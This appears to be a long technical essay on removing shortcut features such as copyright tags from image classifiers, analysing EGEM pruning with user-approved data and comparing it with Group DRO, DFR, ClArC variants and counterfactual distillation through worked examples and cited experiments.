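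Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for training data in *ZIN*. They describe two processes that each draw equally on two sources and produce a label and two features. In one process, the first feature is valid and matches the label 75 percent of the time in both sources, while the second matches it 80 percent of the time in one source and 90 percent in the other. In the other process, the second feature is valid and matches the label 85 percent of the time in both sources, while the first matches it 80 percent of the time in one source and 70 percent in the other. When the sources are merged, the two processes produce data with the same distribution, so no algorithm can learn from the merged data which feature is valid.

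In an experiment on handwritten digits, colour and shape both predicted the label. A method that had to infer each image's source had a test accuracy of 67.2 percent when shape was the valid feature and 17.8 percent when colour was. A method that was given the sources reached 66.4 and 84.7 percent. The user of EGEM has even less information, because the unseen feature does not appear in the approved data at all.

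More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a linear model with normally distributed data, no amount of data can identify the valid features if the spurious ones relate to the label in the same way in every source. They recommend collecting data from more varied sources over collecting more from similar ones. A few dozen winter photographs from another stable could be more useful to the riding school than a thousand of its own taken in summer.

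### Blond hair in celebrity portraits

Linhardt and colleagues looked for gains and losses of this kind in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes. They trained a network that recognised blond hair with 93 percent accuracy and treated it as a third-party model. They did not plant an artifact or target a known one.

Most of the blond people in this collection are women. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, report that blond women make up 14 percent of the training images and blond men 0.85 percent. Their network, which is of a different type, missed 63 percent of the blond men and 19 percent of the blond women. A network can reduce its total errors by treating signs that someone is a man as evidence against blond hair, even though those signs have nothing to do with hair colour.

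The approved data consisted of 200 correctly classified images of each class. To imitate a user who checks explanations, Linhardt and colleagues drew a mask over the area where hair normally appears and accepted an image only if at least 75 percent of the absolute attribution fell inside it. They then applied PCA-EGEM at 5 percent slack, which gave α = 0.01. This is strong pruning, because the last pruned layer keeps at most 1 percent of its strength averaged over all its directions.

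Heatmaps of test images showed that the original network had treated shirt and suit collars as strong evidence against blond hair. After refinement, collars had a much milder effect, while the hair still counted as evidence for blond hair. The mask may explain why the approved data did not protect the collar strategy, since an image in which a collar supplied much of the evidence would have failed the 75 percent test.

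The researchers then measured recall, the share of a group's blond people that the classifier identifies as blond. For each of the 40 attributes, they drew 5,000 test images with that attribute, or all of them if there were fewer. Recall rose substantially in groups where it had been low, including men and people with neckties or goatees. It fell very little in most groups where it had been high, and it hardly changed over the whole test set.

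To check that collars were responsible, they covered the bottom of each image with a picture of a wall and tested the original network again. Recall rose for men and for people with neckties, goatees or sideburns, much as it had after refinement. The wall hides everything in the lower part of the picture, so this test shows where the misleading cue is but cannot separate collars from ties or other clothing. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. It looks for the direction that represents each attribute in a network trained on the same portraits, and its heatmap for "blond hair" marks the necktie area as evidence against that attribute.

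### Hats, blur and the price in precision

Recall fell substantially for people wearing hats and people in blurry photographs, whose hair is hidden or hard to see. Linhardt and colleagues think the original network made up for this with weak cues that correlate with blond hair, such as lipstick or heavy makeup. Images like these are rare, so a sample of 400 probably contained few of them, and PCA-EGEM pruned the use of these cues. The mask would also have excluded any image on which the network relied mostly on lipstick.

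Whether this counts as a loss depends on the task, as with the quilted cloth. In this collection, lipstick is real evidence about hair colour when a portrait is blurry, and a classifier that uses it finds more blond people. It would mislead the classifier in a collection where dark-haired people wear lipstick as often as blond people do.

But precision, the share of people labelled blond who really are blond, rose in these two groups. The refined classifier labels someone blond mainly when the hair is clearly visible, so its blond labels are more reliable. Across all the groups, a gain in recall often came with a loss of precision. To see why, suppose 20 men in a group of 1,000 are blond, and the original classifier misses blond men and mislabels others at roughly the rates Hooker and colleagues measured.

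| | Blond men found | Other men labelled blond | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 7 of 20 | 9 of 980 | 35% | 44% |
| After refinement | 12 of 20 | 24 of 980 | 60% | 33% |

The refined classifier finds five more blond men but makes 32 mistakes in total instead of 22. Because so few of the men are blond, weakening the evidence against "blond" even slightly adds more wrong "blond" labels than correct ones. The trade may be worth it for someone who wants a varied set of blond people, the use Linhardt and colleagues imagine, but someone who wants the fewest errors among men would prefer the original.

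Pruning does not always help rare groups. Hooker and colleagues removed 95 percent of the weights of their blond-hair network to make it smaller, and overall accuracy fell only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. But the rate at which the network wrongly labelled people as blond rose by half for men and by 6 percent for women. They removed weights gradually during training, without an approved sample. PCA-EGEM prunes according to activity on a sample with equal numbers of blond and other people, which may be one reason for the different result. In both studies, the overall figures showed little of how individual groups were affected.

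### Valid features in pruned directions

The approved data may also fail to protect a valid feature that the network represents in the same direction as a shortcut. In the earlier two-neuron layer, PCA-EGEM kept about 88 percent of any difference from the average along (1, 1) and about 1 percent along (1, −1). This removed almost all of the tag's effect, because the tag pushed activations along (1, −1). Suppose a foal has activations of 0.7 and 0.1. Its original score is 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.0, so the classifier labels it a horse. The foal differs from the average of (0.8, 0.8) by (−0.4, −0.4) along (1, 1) and by (0.3, −0.3) along (1, −1). After refinement, its activations are about 0.452 and 0.446, its score is 0.91, and the classifier labels it a car.

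Erogullari and colleagues measured this kind of damage with a known shortcut. They printed a timestamp on 40 percent of the blond portraits and 0.5 percent of the others, and added a white box to half of the portraits with a timestamp and a tenth of the rest. They found the direction that represents the timestamp in the trained network and subtracted it. Accuracy on images with a timestamp improved slightly, but accuracy on clean images fell significantly because the direction also represented other attributes. When they adjusted the directions of all the attributes to be at right angles to each other, the corrected network did well on both kinds of image. That adjustment needs a label for every attribute, including the timestamp, so the user of an unexamined model could not make it.

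*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) describes the same problem in a skin-lesion network. The directions for known artifacts were not at right angles to the directions that separate the diagnoses, so suppressing an artifact could push clean images towards or across the boundary between two classes. An artifact for one class can also be a useful feature for another. For example, stripes might be an artifact for horses but help identify zebras. PCA-EGEM uses the same coefficients for every image and class, so it cannot suppress stripes only for horses.

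Linhardt and colleagues do not recommend refinement in every case. After it failed to improve the mountain-bike classifier even on poisoned images, they advised users to decide based on whether they can tolerate the loss of clean accuracy. This is a sensible minimum, but clean accuracy would not show worse performance on foals or covered horses, since the approved photographs contain neither. It would barely reflect worse performance on people in hats, because they are a small group.

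### The general cost of removing spurious features

Researchers had already studied this question for spurious features they had identified. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) lists two known reasons why removing such features can reduce accuracy. The valid features may be too noisy to determine the answer on their own, or the removal may damage them. The paper then shows that accuracy can fall even when neither reason applies.

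In their simplest example, the correct answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the valid features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. (This α is unrelated to pruning strength.) The training data consist of a single case with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Among the weights that fit this case, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares.

- Without s, the weights on z₁ and z₂ are 2 and 0, and the sum of squares is 4.
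- With s, the weights on z₁, z₂ and s are 1, 0 and 1, and the sum of squares is 2.

The model with s predicts z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂, so it implicitly puts a weight of α on z₂, although the training data contain no information about that weight. The model without s puts a weight of 0 on z₂. The correct weight is 2, so removing s makes the predictions worse whenever α lies between 0 and 4. They worsen most for test groups in which z₂ varies a lot.

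Khani and Liang found unequal effects in real data too. They trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA portraits to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with and without information about earrings.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
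| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy rose by 26 points in the smallest group and fell by 11 points among people who wore both.

Khani and Liang's new reason does not carry over directly to EGEM, because it concerns what a model learns when retrained without the feature, and EGEM does no training. The two older reasons do apply, because hair under a hat is a valid feature too weak to settle the answer, and the foal example involves damage to a valid feature. They also found that removing one spurious feature can make a retrained model rely more on another. EGEM cannot increase a weight, but it can have a similar effect when it prunes evidence that offset another cue, as with the horn detector.

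Later work limits this argument but doesn't refute it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that a spurious feature harms a model only if it is easier to learn than the valid features. Removing a harmless one may therefore reduce accuracy with no benefit. EGEM doesn't distinguish harmful spurious features from harmless ones, because it uses only activity on the approved data.

How much accuracy the model loses also depends on the data. Khani and Liang found that the gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Zhou and colleagues trained on a version of CelebA with a weak spurious correlation, using a method that focuses on the worst-performing group. Accuracy in that group was 91 percent, compared with 89 percent after ordinary training, while overall accuracy was 92 percent instead of 93. On bird photographs, the same method raised worst-group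 accuracy from 84 to 87 percent without lowering overall accuracy. All of this requires examples of the spurious feature, and covering more kinds of feature can increase the loss. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two models that process images and text became more accurate on images with spurious cues as their training covered more kinds of cue, but less accurate on images without them.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) goes further and argues for keeping spurious features and learning how to use them in each new place. Its method uses a model's predictions from stable features as labels for unlabelled images from the new place. The classifier could learn that cloth goes with horses at the stable yard from images of horses whose heads stick out of their rugs, and that cloth goes with cars at the storage firm from images of half-covered cars. The method assumes that the stable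 and spurious features are independent once the label is known, and it needs images from the new place, which the user does not have when they prune the model.

### Finding the losses after deployment

Linhardt and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage. One is to separate features better before pruning, for example by using directions derived from data on how people judge images. They hope a few images would then be enough to describe the correct strategy. BIFOLD also plans to make the method spare useful neurons. Another proposal is to extend the approved data with synthetic images, such as generated prototypes of a class. However, a horse prototype generated from the flawed network might contain a copyright tag, so the user would have to inspect the prototypes before approving them.

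The proposal that most directly addresses covered horses is to keep the original network and compare its answers with the refined network's after deployment. The two networks differ only because of the pruning, so a disagreement shows that a pruned feature mattered for that image. Linhardt and colleagues found that refinement generally changed output scores little on clean images and often much more on poisoned ones, so disagreements should be concentrated in images where unseen features appear.

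When two networks disagree in a two-class task, exactly one is right, but the disagreement does not show which. Hooker and colleagues compared 30 pruned with 30 unpruned networks trained to recognize blond hair, and picked out the images on which the most common answer differed between the two groups. Accuracy on those images was about 50 percent, compared with nearly 95 percent overall, and rare groups were over-represented among them. They propose that a person inspect such images, which requires no labels for gender or age.

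At the stable yard, the two horse classifiers would disagree on exactly the photographs that show cloth, and anyone who looked at a few would see horses in rugs. EGEM scales activations in an extra layer and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the user could then set the cloth neuron's coefficient back to 1. With PCA-EGEM, the user would have to restore a whole direction, which would also restore any shortcut that shares it.

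## What does the user's approval contribute, and what if it is wrong?

Neither the explanations nor the user's agreement with them appears in Linhardt and colleagues' simplified pruning rule:

c_i = E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ).

The user's approval therefore only decides which images count, both in the average E and in the accuracy check that sets the pruning strength.

### Approval as a filter

Suppose two people at the riding school check the same 400 photographs. One studies each heatmap for a minute, and the other only glances at it. If both keep all 400, EGEM gives them the same refined network. The closer check changes the network only if it leads the first person to throw out a photograph.

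This filter is crude because the user has to accept or reject each photograph as a whole. If a heatmap lies mostly on the horse and partly on a tag, accepting the photograph protects the tag neuron along with the horse neuron, while rejecting it discards evidence that the horse neuron is useful. A rejected photograph doesn't count against the tag neuron either, however clearly it shows the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting users mark which parts of an explanation are correct so that the method can treat correct and incorrect parts separately.

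A noisy heatmap can do harm only by misleading the user about which images to keep. It cannot distort the coefficients.

Checking answers and checking explanations remove different images. In the first two-neuron example, the classifier mistakes a tagged car for a horse, so checking answers removes that photograph. It classifies a tagged horse correctly because the shortcut gives the right answer there, so only checking explanations can remove that one. A user who checks only the answers therefore keeps exactly those tagged photographs on which the shortcut works.

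### How the researchers simulated approval

No one judged explanations in Linhardt and colleagues' benchmarks. The researchers counted every correctly classified image without the artifact as approved and removed the images that contained it. In the mountain bike images, the artifact was a grey frame, which a program detected by checking the colour of several pixels along the image border. The researchers found the marks in the carton images and the coloured patches in the skin lesion images by hand.

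This procedure relies on the researchers' knowledge of what the artifact looked like, which a user lacks. The researchers also kept images that a user might have rejected, such as a carton that the network recognised by its background. The benchmarks therefore show how well pruning works after a nearly perfect check for the artifact, but not how well a user would do that check.

The hair mask in the blond-hair experiment came closer to a real check, but an image can pass its 75 percent threshold while the model still uses a shortcut. If the hair contributes 3 to the score and a shirt collar contributes −1, the hair has 3 / 4 = 75 percent of the absolute attribution, so the image passes even though the collar has cancelled a third of the evidence for blond hair. Such images would partly protect the collar strategy from pruning, which may be one reason refinement weakened the effect of collars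 without removing it.

### One overlooked photograph

A user's data can contain the artifact, especially if they come from the same source as the training data, as most of Linhardt and colleagues' approved images did. If they had not filtered the images, 700 random images of an affected class would have included about 307 marked cartons, 20 framed mountain bikes or 10 moles with patches, depending on the class.

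The classifier with body, rider and tag neurons shows what happens if the user misses some. Its tag neuron has a weight of 2, and a tag raises that neuron's activation to 10. λ is 0.1, and the classifier answers "horse" when the score is above 1.

| Tagged photographs among 700 approved | Mean squared activation | Coefficient | Score of a tagged car | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.02 | car |
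| 1 | 0.143 | 0.588 | 11.8 | horse |
| 7 | 1 | 0.909 | 18.2 | horse |
| 70 | 10 | 0.990 | 19.8 | horse |

A single overlooked tagged photograph is enough to bring the mistake back. The tagged car's score stays below 1 only if the coefficient is below 0.05, which requires a mean squared activation below about 0.0053. One tagged photograph exceeds that limit in any approved set of fewer than 19,000. Stronger pruning does not necessarily help. At λ = 1.27, which cut the rider neuron to 44 percent in the earlier example, the tag neuron would keep 10 percent of its strength, and the tagged car would still score 2.

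PCA-EGEM has the same weakness. One photograph among 700 that lies 10 units from the average in some direction adds about 0.14 to the variance in that direction.

The damage depends on how strongly the overlooked tag activates the neuron. A faint tag with an activation of 0.2 would raise the mean squared activation by only 0.00006. But a mark that people barely notice can still activate a neuron strongly. Wrongly rejecting a few sound photographs usually does much less harm, unless they are the only ones that show some valid feature, such as a foal. A user who is unsure about a photograph should therefore usually leave it out.

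Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge that users may wrongly conclude that a model is free of shortcuts because they are inattentive, do not know how to read explanations or have too many to review. They suggest grouping similar explanations so that unusual ones stand out, or showing users a smaller representative sample. But if only one photograph in the dataset had a tag, a representative sample of 50 would probably leave it out. Linhardt and colleagues report no test with artifacts left in the approved data.

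### Do explanations reveal a shortcut nobody has named?

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can expose a shortcut that the user does not know about. They trained classifiers to estimate age groups from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise ten breeds of dog. To create a shortcut, they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

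They then added the signal to images that a classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction changed to the class with the signal. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every class and all three signals.

Their cause-for-concern measure simulates a user whose images do not contain the signal. It uses an index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, to compare the heatmaps that a spurious model and a normal model produce for the same signal-free images. A high value means that the heatmaps are unlikely to alert the user. The values for the hospital tag were as follows.

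| Attribution method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was from 0.2 to 0.4, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the heatmaps looked rather different. Guided Backpropagation scored higher, but they cite research showing that methods of its type hardly respond to a network's higher layers, so its heatmaps might look alike whatever the model had learned.

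A difference between heatmaps would not help a user who has only one model, since they have no second model to compare it with. Two normal models trained from different random weights might also differ this much, and the tables do not include that comparison. The measure is therefore weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests.

The study with 200 participants is more direct. About half had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. They compared three types of explanation with a control condition that showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

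| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious model. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have caused some doubt. But doubting a whole model does not help an EGEM user decide which photographs to remove. Only concept scores combined with a warning lowered the rating to 2, and concept scores test only for concepts someone has thought to name.

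### Traces that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that takes one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious model.

The researchers used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and three artifacts: a small square, a stripe and random noise. For each artifact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on the other 30 of each. Its score is its accuracy, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The scores below are for heatmaps from Integrated Gradients on images without the artifact.

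| Artifact | dSprites, class with the shortcut | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, class with the shortcut | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 90% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Noise | 86% | 61% | 100% | 98% |

The detector was almost always right on the 3dshapes images, although the researchers saw nothing in the heatmaps of the other classes that would alert a person. This result qualifies the earlier argument about two classifiers that differ only in their tag weight, because real networks that learn a shortcut during training seem to differ in other ways too. This may be because a network that can use the tag learns less about the shape.

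A user could not easily build such a detector. Building one requires many models trained with and without the same artifact, but the user has one model and does not know what the artifact is. The shapes are also much simpler than X-rays or photographs.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the cause-for-concern measure. They tested it on artificial heatmaps, some that marked the artifact perfectly and some that were pure noise. The measure barely distinguished them, giving 0.991 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, while Cardozo's score gave 82 percent and 51 percent. But Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The two groups must have computed similarity differently, so the criticism may not fully apply to the original figures.

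### Heatmaps that highlight whatever stands out

A more recent experiment raises doubts about what an approved heatmap means. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks in *Feature salience* to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish the two. A third version had no watermark.

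The networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 on test images with the same pattern to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But all five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, highlighted the watermark for every network, even those that had never seen one in training. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variance in how much importance the methods gave that area, while the training data explained at most 3 percent.

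This is less of a problem for EGEM than for other uses of heatmaps. A user can filter the approved data by noticing the watermark, without knowing whether the model uses it, and a heatmap that always highlights watermarks makes them easier to notice. If heatmaps exaggerated the role of a tag, the user would lose only some usable images.

Clark and colleagues also found that the heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter. A heatmap that highlights the horse may therefore reflect little more than the horse's clear outline, and so be weak evidence that the model recognises horses in a sound way. Cues without sharp edges may not show up at all. When Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marks only the signal, the similarity was 0.47 to 0.88 for the hospital tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blurred background.

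### How well people judge explanations

People can check explanations well when they know what a correct one looks like. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 713 people in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. In the first, 359 participants each saw 40 blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, and 60 percent of the boxes were correct. The participants' corrections were generally good, and the order of correct and wrong boxes had only small effects. But everyone knew that the box should enclose the face, and every error was visible.

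Experts can miss visible errors when they are focused on another task. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0 percent without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image explanations reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An EGEM user who is looking for flaws in the model might do better, since the clinicians were focused on diagnosing patients.

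The form of an explanation also affects how well people understand it and, to a lesser extent, whether they see that a model is biased. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports an experiment on charts that explain biased models. Adding explicit values for the size and direction of each feature's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, but raised perceived bias by only 0.22 and lowered trust by 0.26.

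Explanations can also mislead. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict a classifier's answers. Uninformative explanations left them worse at it than no explanation. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a crowdsourced experiment that tested three levels of added content in a biased model's explanations.

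None of these experiments asked people to approve images one by one for pruning. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes close, because its participants marked individual concepts as spurious on four tasks. But it covered only six sessions with computer science graduate students, too few to estimate how often ordinary users miss a shortcut.

### What the evidence means for pruning

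Linhardt and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' result as a reason to prune without waiting for anyone to detect a shortcut. The argument is strongest when the artifact never occurs in the user's data, because even a perfect judge would find nothing to object to. Approval also adds little protection in that case, since the data are clean whether or not anyone inspects them.

If the artifact does occur in the user's data, the same evidence counts against the method, because people who miss shortcuts will approve images that contain them. Suppose 1.5 percent of the user's images have the artifact, as with the coloured patches on moles, and the user catches four out of five. Each image then has a 0.3 percent chance of containing the artifact and being approved. If the user starts with 700 images, about two with the artifact get through on average, and each can preserve the shortcut. The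 chance that none gets through is 0.997⁷⁰⁰, or about 12 percent.

The source of the images therefore matters more than how carefully the user inspects them. Photographs from a source unrelated to the training data are safer than a larger, thoroughly checked set from the original collection.

The pruning formula could help the user find overlooked artifacts. For each neuron, the user can calculate how much the mean squared activation would fall without the photograph that activates the neuron most. In the example with one tagged photograph, it would fall from 0.143 to 0.0001 for the tag neuron, so the user would know to look at that photograph again. Linhardt and colleagues did not test this check, and it would miss an artifact that appears in many approved images. It would also flag the only photograph of a foal, but the user could see that the foal is not an artifact.

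## How does it compare with methods that must see the shortcut first?

EGEM works best when the user's data do not contain the artifact, and a single overlooked tag can undo its correction. Most other methods learn what to correct from examples of the artifact, so they need it in the data. Some need labels that mark which images contain it, and another needs a program that can draw it and a teacher who can tell that it doesn't matter.

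### Labels for every group

Suppose a training set has 480 tagged horses, 20 untagged horses, 480 untagged cars and 20 tagged cars. A classifier that uses only the tag is right on 96 percent of the images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so those 40 images have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) gives them far more weight by minimizing the error of the worst-performing group, but it needs a group label for every training image.

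Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes less compute because it refits only the network's last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Half of the tagged images in that set show cars, so the tag no longer predicts the label. Bender and colleagues point out that 20 tagged cars cannot represent the variety of cars, however much weight they get. Each further artifact also doubles the number of groups, from four with one artifact to sixteen with three.

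The two tagged groups are empty in the riding school's photographs, so Group DRO can only balance horses against cars. It leaves the silent tag neuron's weights almost unchanged, as Retrain did in the original EGEM tests. DFR becomes the Ridge baseline from those tests, which can drop a silent neuron through its penalty on large weights rather than through balancing.

### A direction for the artifact

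Class artifact compensation (ClArC) looks for the direction in which an artifact pushes a layer's activations. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, proposed cleaning the training data, and the extended version of that paper, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, added ways to correct the model itself. The projective version, P-ClArC, fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of images with the artifact from those without it. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give the artifact's direction **v**. An extra layer then replaces the activations **a** with

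**a** − **v**(**v**ᵀ(**a** − **z**)),

where **z** is the average over images without the artifact. Every image ends up with the same value along **v**, and nothing else changes.

In the two-neuron layer used earlier for PCA-EGEM, the tag pushed activations along (1, −1), and a tagged car had activations of 0.4 and 0. P-ClArC changes these activations to 0.2 and 0.2, the same as an untagged car's, and lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.4. With PCA-EGEM, the score was 0.55. P-ClArC's formula is PCA-EGEM's with coefficients of 0 along one known direction and 1 along all the others.

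P-ClArC can still damage valid features even when the shortcut's direction is known. The foal with activations of 0.7 and 0.1 also lies partly along (1, −1), so P-ClArC moves it to 0.4 and 0.4 and the classifier classifies it as a car, as it did after PCA-EGEM. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts are orthogonal to **v**.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, still represented the artifact as a direction but changed the network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, RR-ClArC, retrains the layers above the chosen one with a penalty equal to the squared product of the artifact's direction and the gradient of the output. The gradient of the horse score in the example is its pair of weights, (3, −1). Its product with the artifact's direction, (1, −1), is 4, so the penalty is 16. Weights of 1 and 1 would bring the penalty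 to zero and still give an untagged horse its old score of 2.8. The penalty can apply to one class only, so RR-ClArC could stop a network from using stripes as evidence for horses while still letting it use them for zebras, which PCA-EGEM cannot do.

Dreyer and colleagues compute the direction as

**h** = Σ (**a** − **ā**)(t − t̄),

summed over the images, where t is 1 if the image has the artifact and 0 if not, and the bars mark averages. They checked it by adding known artifacts to images and measuring how the activations really moved. In a VGG-16 network its alignment with the average movement was above 90 percent, against less than 60 percent for directions from linear classifiers of the kind P-ClArC fits.

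If no image has the artifact, every t is 0, so t̄ and every term in the formula are also 0, and **h** is zero. P-ClArC then returns the activations unchanged. RR-ClArC's penalty is zero for any network, which leaves only ordinary retraining.

A perfect correlation between artifact and class causes a different failure. If every horse in the data has a tag and no car does, the formula cannot separate the tag from the horse. With one tagged horse at (1.6, 1.2) and one untagged car at (0.2, 0.2), it gives **h** = (0.7, 0.5), which points mostly along the horse direction. Projecting that out would lower the score of an untagged horse from 2.8 to −0.3. These methods therefore need images with and without the artifact, including some exceptions to the correlation, such as untagged horses or tagged cars.

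Finding such images can be hard. Anders and colleagues trained two small networks on data that included images with a grey patch, then used a published technique for spotting planted backdoors to pick out those images. The technique ranked them perfectly when they had been relabelled as "airplane", as an attacker would do, but did barely better than chance when the patch merely appeared on a quarter of the real airplanes. Later work automates more of the search. Pahde et al. (2025, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*) found and reduced shortcuts on four medical datasets, and Kuhn et al. (2025, *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*) found and reduced shortcuts with little human labelling. Both methods must still detect a shortcut before correcting it.

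### A generator and a teacher

Bender and colleagues' counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes its own examples of the shortcut, using the same edited images and teacher that they use to choose a model. If the teacher judges that an edit changed the classifier's answer without changing the class, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. It then retrains the classifier on the enlarged data and repeats the cycle.

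Drawing a copyright tag in the corner of a car photograph may be the easiest way to make the horse classifier answer "horse". The teacher still sees a car and labels the image "car", which provides the kind of example that the original training data lacked. The teacher has to know what a horse looks like but doesn't need to suspect that the classifier relies on tags.

None of this helps if the generator cannot draw a tag, the likely outcome if it learned only from the riding school's photographs.

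| Method | What the user must supply | Effect if no image has the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training image | Balances the classes only |
| DFR | A small set balanced across groups | Same as Ridge |
| P-ClArC | Labelled images with and without the artifact | None |
| RR-ClArC | The same | Ordinary retraining |
| CFKD | A generator that can draw the artifact, and a teacher | Probably none on that artifact |
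| EGEM | Approved images without the artifact | This is its intended use |

### The 2025 comparison

In October 2025 Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with the other corrections on five image datasets, each with two classes and one known shortcut.

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square decides the class, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** the copyright tag on the portraits is more opaque or less so depending on whether the person smiles.
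- **Blond:** the shortcut for blond hair is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the task is to find cancer in tissue slides, and the shortcut is the look of each hospital's slides.
- **Follicles:** the task is to stage ovarian follicles in rats by their cell layers, and the shortcut is their size.

For the first four datasets, each method had 1,000 images, and the researchers set the correlation between shortcut and label to 0.96. If that is an ordinary correlation coefficient and the classes are equally common, about 20 images go against the shortcut. The shortcut is weaker in the follicle data, where about 82 percent of the 1,507 images follow it.

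The score is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. A classifier that used only the shortcut would be right in two groups and wrong in two, scoring 50.

| Dataset | Original | Random edits by a generator | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
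| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on four datasets and second to RR-ClArC on the tissue slides. Its lead on blond hair was only 1.6 points.

The methods were not tested under equal conditions, and it is hard to say which ones benefited. Those that need group labels got perfect ones, which a real user would rarely have. But in most of these experiments CFKD's teacher was a second network, trained on data from which the researchers had removed the artificial correlation. A user with such data could train the classifier on them directly. CFKD also improved the classifier with a human teacher, in a test on the squares with a weaker correlation, whereas a teacher who answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. The generator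 matters as much as the teacher. CFKD did not improve the tissue classifier when any of three older generators replaced the researchers' own.

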